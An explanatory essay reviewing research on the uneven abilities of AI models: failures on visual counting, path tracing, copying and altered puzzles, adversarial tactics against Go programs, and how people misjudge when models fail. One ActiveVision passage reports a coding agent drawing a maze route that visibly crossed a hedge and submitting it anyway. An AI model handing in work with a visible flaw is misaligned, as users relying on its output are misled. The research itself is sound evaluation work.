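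*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared which exam questions are hard for students with which are hard for models. Its "savant rate" is the share of the third hardest for students that more than 90% of models solve, and its "brittleness rate" is the share of the third easiest for students that fewer than half of models solve. Whether models got a question wrong was only weakly related to how hard students found it. However, more than half of the questions were so easy for models that they provided almost no information about which ones models find harder.

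### Humanity's First Exam

Google's *Humanity's First Exam*, from November 2026, avoids that problem by concentrating on questions that models get wrong. Kelly and colleagues collected mistakes that people had shared on social media and sorted them into single skills, such as counting objects or reordering a list. They then wrote new questions that were simple to explain, needed no expertise and would make a leading model's failure look absurd. For example, a model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

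Kelly and colleagues wrote three close variants of each seed question by changing details such as names or the layout of a picture. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one seed and three variants. Pictures appear in 79 families. Each of the 18 models attempted every prompt six times, without search, code or other tools. From these runs, the researchers estimated pass^4 for each prompt, which is the chance that four runs would all be right. They then multiplied the four estimates in each family to get the chance that all 16 runs would be right. The table shows results for six of the models.

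| Model | One run | All four runs of a prompt | All 16 runs across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Small differences between models on a single run become large ones across a family. Opus 5.5 is about 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 29 points behind in the last.

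Most of Astra's failures were repeatable. It got at least one of four runs right on 97.9% of prompts and all four right on 97.5%, so running it again would hardly help. If each run had failed independently 2.2% of the time, Astra would have got all 16 runs right in only about 70% of families. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from prompts that a model failed on every run, and half from prompts that it failed on only some runs.

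Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers by cause, and a second model's classifications matched in 84% of cases. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The tested models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) or miscounted objects (23%). In 40% of the failed prompt-model pairs, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, though that share was 32% in the second model's classification.

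Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its score across whole families from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions. Across the 18 models, more reasoning raised scores by an average of 28.5 points on questions with strict constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects.

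Small models also made errors that are hard to imagine a person making. On simple text procedures, such as reordering a string, 132 combinations of prompt and model failed, 111 of them involving the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the response contained the right result, derived step by step, but gave a different final answer.

### How people did on the exam

Four people answered each seed question with only pen and paper or a plain notepad. On the 136 seeds in the final exam, they were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8%, but its score includes the variants, which nobody gave to people. It is still probably more accurate than a typical unaided person, even on questions the researchers chose to expose foolish mistakes by models.

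People and models did worse on different kinds of questions. People answered 76% of the mathematical and algorithmic seeds and 84% of the vision seeds correctly, while models averaged 98% and 83%. Only the order of the two categories can be compared, not the percentages, because the human figures cover all 315 candidate seeds and the models' figures cover the 136 that survived. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Within the final set, models were slightly less accurate on seeds that all four people solved (89%) than on seeds that three of the four solved (93%).

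Error rates on everyday questions are probably lower than these, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model on a small panel had failed it. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, which weakens the effect of this selection but doesn't remove it. Newer models often share their predecessors' weaknesses, and the researchers also used the tested models' answers when deciding which prompts to drop.

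The human figure is probably too high for a similar reason. The researchers dropped any seed that fewer than three of the four people solved, then used the same people's answers to calculate the 90.8%. Before any seeds were dropped, the figure was 80.3%. A question that half of people can answer still has a 31% chance of passing this filter, so a new group of people would probably do a little worse on the final seeds. But a later check removed ambiguous questions, which would have legitimately raised human accuracy.

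The researchers also didn't test whether people could get every question in a family right. If each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, a person would get all 16 right in only 21% of families. Real people would probably do better, because someone who understands a task tends to get its variants right too. Without a measurement, we don't know whether a person would beat GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%.

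### Pictures that need more than one look

People can do far better than models on other visual tasks. GPT-5.5, a model from earlier in 2026, got 84.5% of its runs right on *Humanity's First Exam* but solved only 10.6% of the puzzles in ActiveVision, a test that people also find easy.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ActiveVision, a set of 17 tasks that a person solves by looking back at a picture repeatedly. In one task, the person follows a rope through a tangle and lists the labels along it. Others involve counting closed loops of rope or finding which parts of two similar panels differ. The shapes and positions are too irregular to describe briefly, so a model can't summarize the picture once and work from the summary.

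Three people averaged 96.1% accuracy on the 85 pictures and took about 34 seconds on each. GPT-5.5 solved nine, and Claude Fable 5 solved three. GPT-5.5 solved two even when the researchers left the picture out. Raising its reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased the cost almost a hundredfold, but accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%.

Models undercounted objects, and missed a larger share as the true number grew. When tracing a path, they usually went wrong within the first two steps. When comparing panels, they tended to report no changes, and missed between 73% and 100% of the real differences.

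Models did better when they could write and run code. As a coding agent, Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the puzzles, mostly those where a program could crop and measure the shapes. But all three agents tested scored zero on counting tangled loops. In one maze, an agent's code classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor. The agent drew the resulting route on the picture, where a person would have seen it cross the hedge, and still submitted it.

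Each ActiveVision task had only five pictures, and a count that was off by one scored the same as a wild guess. The models tested also predate GPT-6. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the share of families with all 16 runs correct rose from 51.7% for GPT-5.5 to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the newest models may do much better on ActiveVision too.

### Known problems with a changed detail

Researchers can also find surprising failures by altering problems that models can already solve. The best-known early example is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), which changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell for every model tested when only the numbers changed. Adding one irrelevant statement cut accuracy by up to 65%. In a problem about counting the kiwis someone picked over three days, some models subtracted five kiwis that were described as smaller than average.

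Models still sometimes answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. In 8% of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*, the model either answered the original version of a well-known puzzle after the researchers had changed a key detail, or accepted a false premise. These errors are far less common than vision errors.

The exam's seeds and variants were about equally hard, with scores differing by at most 4.5 points for any of the top 12 models. But the seeds were new too, so the models had not memorized them, and the small difference doesn't show that changing the details of a memorized problem no longer lowers scores.

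*FormInv* (2026) tests whether models give consistent answers when the wording of a theorem changes but its meaning doesn't. On a set of fairly easy theorems, nine models had accuracies of 86% to 96%, and the more accurate ones were almost always more consistent. On 100 harder theorems, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%, that link disappeared. All nine models scored at least 17% on the test's measure of inconsistency. The two models that reason before answering, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, were the most consistent. Both are now old, and newer reasoning models may be even more consistent. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a model's consistency on hard problems by its record on easy ones.

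### Copying long, repetitive text

Copying requires no understanding, yet several leading models from the first half of 2026 couldn't do it reliably. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on copying strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols that used only two different symbols. A copy counted as correct only if every symbol matched. The paper also tested the models on turning lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. Accuracy fell as the input got longer, often to well below 50%.

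Repetition made copying harder. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some symbols at random. The fewer symbols they changed, the more exact repetitions remained and the less often the models copied the string correctly.

Models may combine two methods when they copy text. In the first, the model looks up the symbol at the same position in the original. In the second, it finds where the last few symbols it copied appear in the original and copies whatever comes next. The second method works well on ordinary prose, where long sequences of words rarely repeat. In the string 0110111, however, "011" is followed by 0 the first time and by 1 the second, so a model that matches only those three symbols can't tell which should come next.

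Wen and colleagues found signs of both methods inside a small model they had trained. They couldn't inspect the commercial models, so the explanation is still a conjecture for those. But it fits both patterns of failure, since repetition disrupts the matching method and the position method may not work on strings longer than those in the training data.

The researchers also proved that a simple two-layer network can copy strings perfectly up to a certain length, so the difficulty is in learning the solution through training, not in representing it. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B still failed after extra training on copying. Changing how the model represents position did help. Most language models use the distance between two tokens, which in copying depends on the length of the string. Wen and colleagues instead gave each token a line number and a column number, so that a symbol and its copy on a later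 line are in matching columns. A fairly small model with this design, also trained on copying, was almost perfect on one type of two-symbol string.

The test was harsh in some ways. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models ran with reasoning switched off, and Gemini ran with reasoning set to low. The test also used deliberately repetitive strings, and a model with access to code could copy any of them with one short command. But agents have to copy settings and data from one place to another, and one wrong digit in a list of measurements is easy to miss.

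### Amateur tactics against superhuman Go programs

Go programs, though not language models, show that a system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays better than any human (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Their program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though it lost to amateurs.

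It did so by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to save its stones. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested defenses that included training on positions from the attack, training through repeated rounds of attack and defense, and using a different kind of network. Some of these defenses stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same ring. KataGo's record in ordinary games didn't reveal the problem because good players have no reason to play this way. Similarly, a low error rate on typical tasks is weak evidence of how a system will perform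 against someone looking for its weak spots.

### What causes the failures

Weak visual perception is the explanation with the strongest evidence. It accounts for almost three quarters of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*. More reasoning barely helps on visual tasks, though it should help if the models saw the pictures correctly and then reasoned badly. Code helps most on the ActiveVision tasks where a program can do the measuring for the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that current models convert a picture into a fixed sequence of tokens once, while a person keeps looking back at it. They add that a model could still shift its attention among those tokens as it reasons, so the design alone doesn't prove that models can't look again. Poor vision can't explain why a model fails to copy a string of text.

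Reliance on familiar patterns explains more of the text failures, including the altered puzzles and probably the copying errors. But frontier models can do more than repeat what they have seen. GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize reports that it turned each game's mechanics into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to plan moves. This suggests that models do well on an unfamiliar task if they can express it in symbols, which is hard to do with a tangle of rope.

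A third explanation is that models are best at whatever their training rewards. Developers have strong reasons to improve programming and mathematics, and programs can check the answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that training with such rewards may make models more jagged by pushing them toward specific goals, but they present this as a possibility to investigate. The idea is plausible, but a program can check a count of coffee mugs as easily as a sum, so if rewards are the cause, developers must have given counting less attention. The copying study suggests that more attention isn't always enough, since extra training on the exact task did not fix Qwen3-8B. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with different rewards and compare their strengths and weaknesses.

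*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that models lack some general abilities, such as metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). People can use metacognition to make up for other weaknesses, as when a student who gets a bad grade notices the problem and works harder. Some of the exam results fit this idea. When OpenAI's models failed a prompt, they expressed doubt or offered an alternative only 7% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's and 39% for Anthropic's. But Kelly and colleagues didn't count how often the models hedged when they were right, so even Anthropic's 39% doesn't show that its models can tell when they are wrong.

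### Can people predict the failures?

If people knew where a model would fail, they could do those tasks themselves. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people predict what a model will get right. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then revised the estimate after seeing how a model had answered a different question. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples across 79 kinds of task.

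For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the second answer didn't change anyone's estimate. The changes that did occur were consistent enough for a program to partly predict them from the text of the questions. For example, people who see a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to do elementary mathematics but conclude nothing about Japanese literature. This is a sensible way to judge a person, but it can lead to serious mistakes about a model.

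Vafa and colleagues show that a better model can therefore do worse in use. Let *h*(*x*) be the share of a person's questions that are question *x*, and let *t*(*x*) be 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. The accuracy that the person experiences is

Σ *h*(*x*) × *t*(*x*)

However, *h* depends on the model, because people choose their questions according to what they think it can do. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions in each of the three subjects. The user sees that the first model is limited, asks it only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The second model seems good at all mathematics, so the user asks it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

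The second model is still more useful if a wrong answer does little harm. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, the user is better off with the first. The survey results follow the same pattern. When mistakes did little harm, larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them, but when mistakes did serious harm, the largest models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because people had become overconfident about them after a short interaction. GPT-4 is now very old, and current models fail far fewer of these questions. Higher accuracy doesn't remove the problem, though, because people also trust better models with more important work.

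People also revise their beliefs about an AI's accuracy too little when they see new evidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants saw evidence of an AI's accuracy on tasks involving grammar, travel and pictures. They typically changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The higher their estimate, the more likely they were to hand the decision to the AI.

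Even a user who learned perfectly from a model's past answers would struggle to predict some of the failures on *Humanity's First Exam*. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family of four similar prompts, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly in every run. A user who had tested the model on those three would have good reason to trust it with the fourth. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three prompts together had only 11 failed runs. Since different models tend to fail on the same prompt, another model's mistake on a question may be a better guide to whether a model will fail it than that model's own success on a similar question.

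Published benchmark scores are not much help either. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) represents all possible tasks as a line, with gaps between the points where a model's knowledge is reliable. The average uncertainty inside a gap is proportional to its length *X* (*X*/6 in the paper's units). A benchmark that gives every gap equal weight will underestimate the uncertainty users face, because more of their questions fall into the long gaps.

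Suppose there are two gaps, of lengths 1 and 9. The benchmark reports the plain average of 1/6 and 9/6, which is 0.83. If users' questions are spread evenly along the line, nine out of ten fall in the long gap, so the users' average is 0.1 × 1/6 + 0.9 × 9/6, or 1.37. Users who learn to avoid the long gap will do better, but this requires finding it first.

### Is jaggedness only a human yardstick?

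One objection is that models look jagged only because people use themselves as the measure. Morris and colleagues accept that the concept is "inherently anthropocentric", and their definition counts a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match ours. People's abilities are also uneven, and would look jagged if measured against a model's. One candidate question for *Humanity's First Exam* asked about an event that had never happened, and three of four people named a real treaty. People also did worse at logical deduction than at almost any task involving a picture.

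The objection is right about the word, but the failures are no less important. People use what they know about other people to decide which tasks to give a model and which answers to check. The consultants in the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues would have done better on the business case if they had known to ignore GPT-4. An expert who can solve a hard problem can nearly always solve a much easier one in the same field, so it is natural to check the hard parts of a model's work and skip the easy ones, even though the model may have made its mistake there.

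These decisions depend on whether failures are predictable, not on whether they resemble human ones. A pocket calculator's abilities are extremely uneven by human standards, but people know what it can't do. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) hypothesized that errors on easy tasks would put people off a tool more than errors on hard ones, because they make the tool seem less predictable. But it also notes that failing only on easy tasks is a consistent pattern, which users may recognize as clearly as they would a pattern of failing only on hard ones.

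Morris and colleagues want developers to publish profiles of each model's strengths and weaknesses, and want AI courses to teach people about jaggedness. Teaching may have limited effects, since *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that people's knowledge of AI didn't reliably influence how much they delegated, though the study didn't test lessons on jaggedness. People could usefully learn from a profile that a model is worse at counting objects than at algebra, but they couldn't use it to predict which one of four nearly identical counting questions the model will get wrong.
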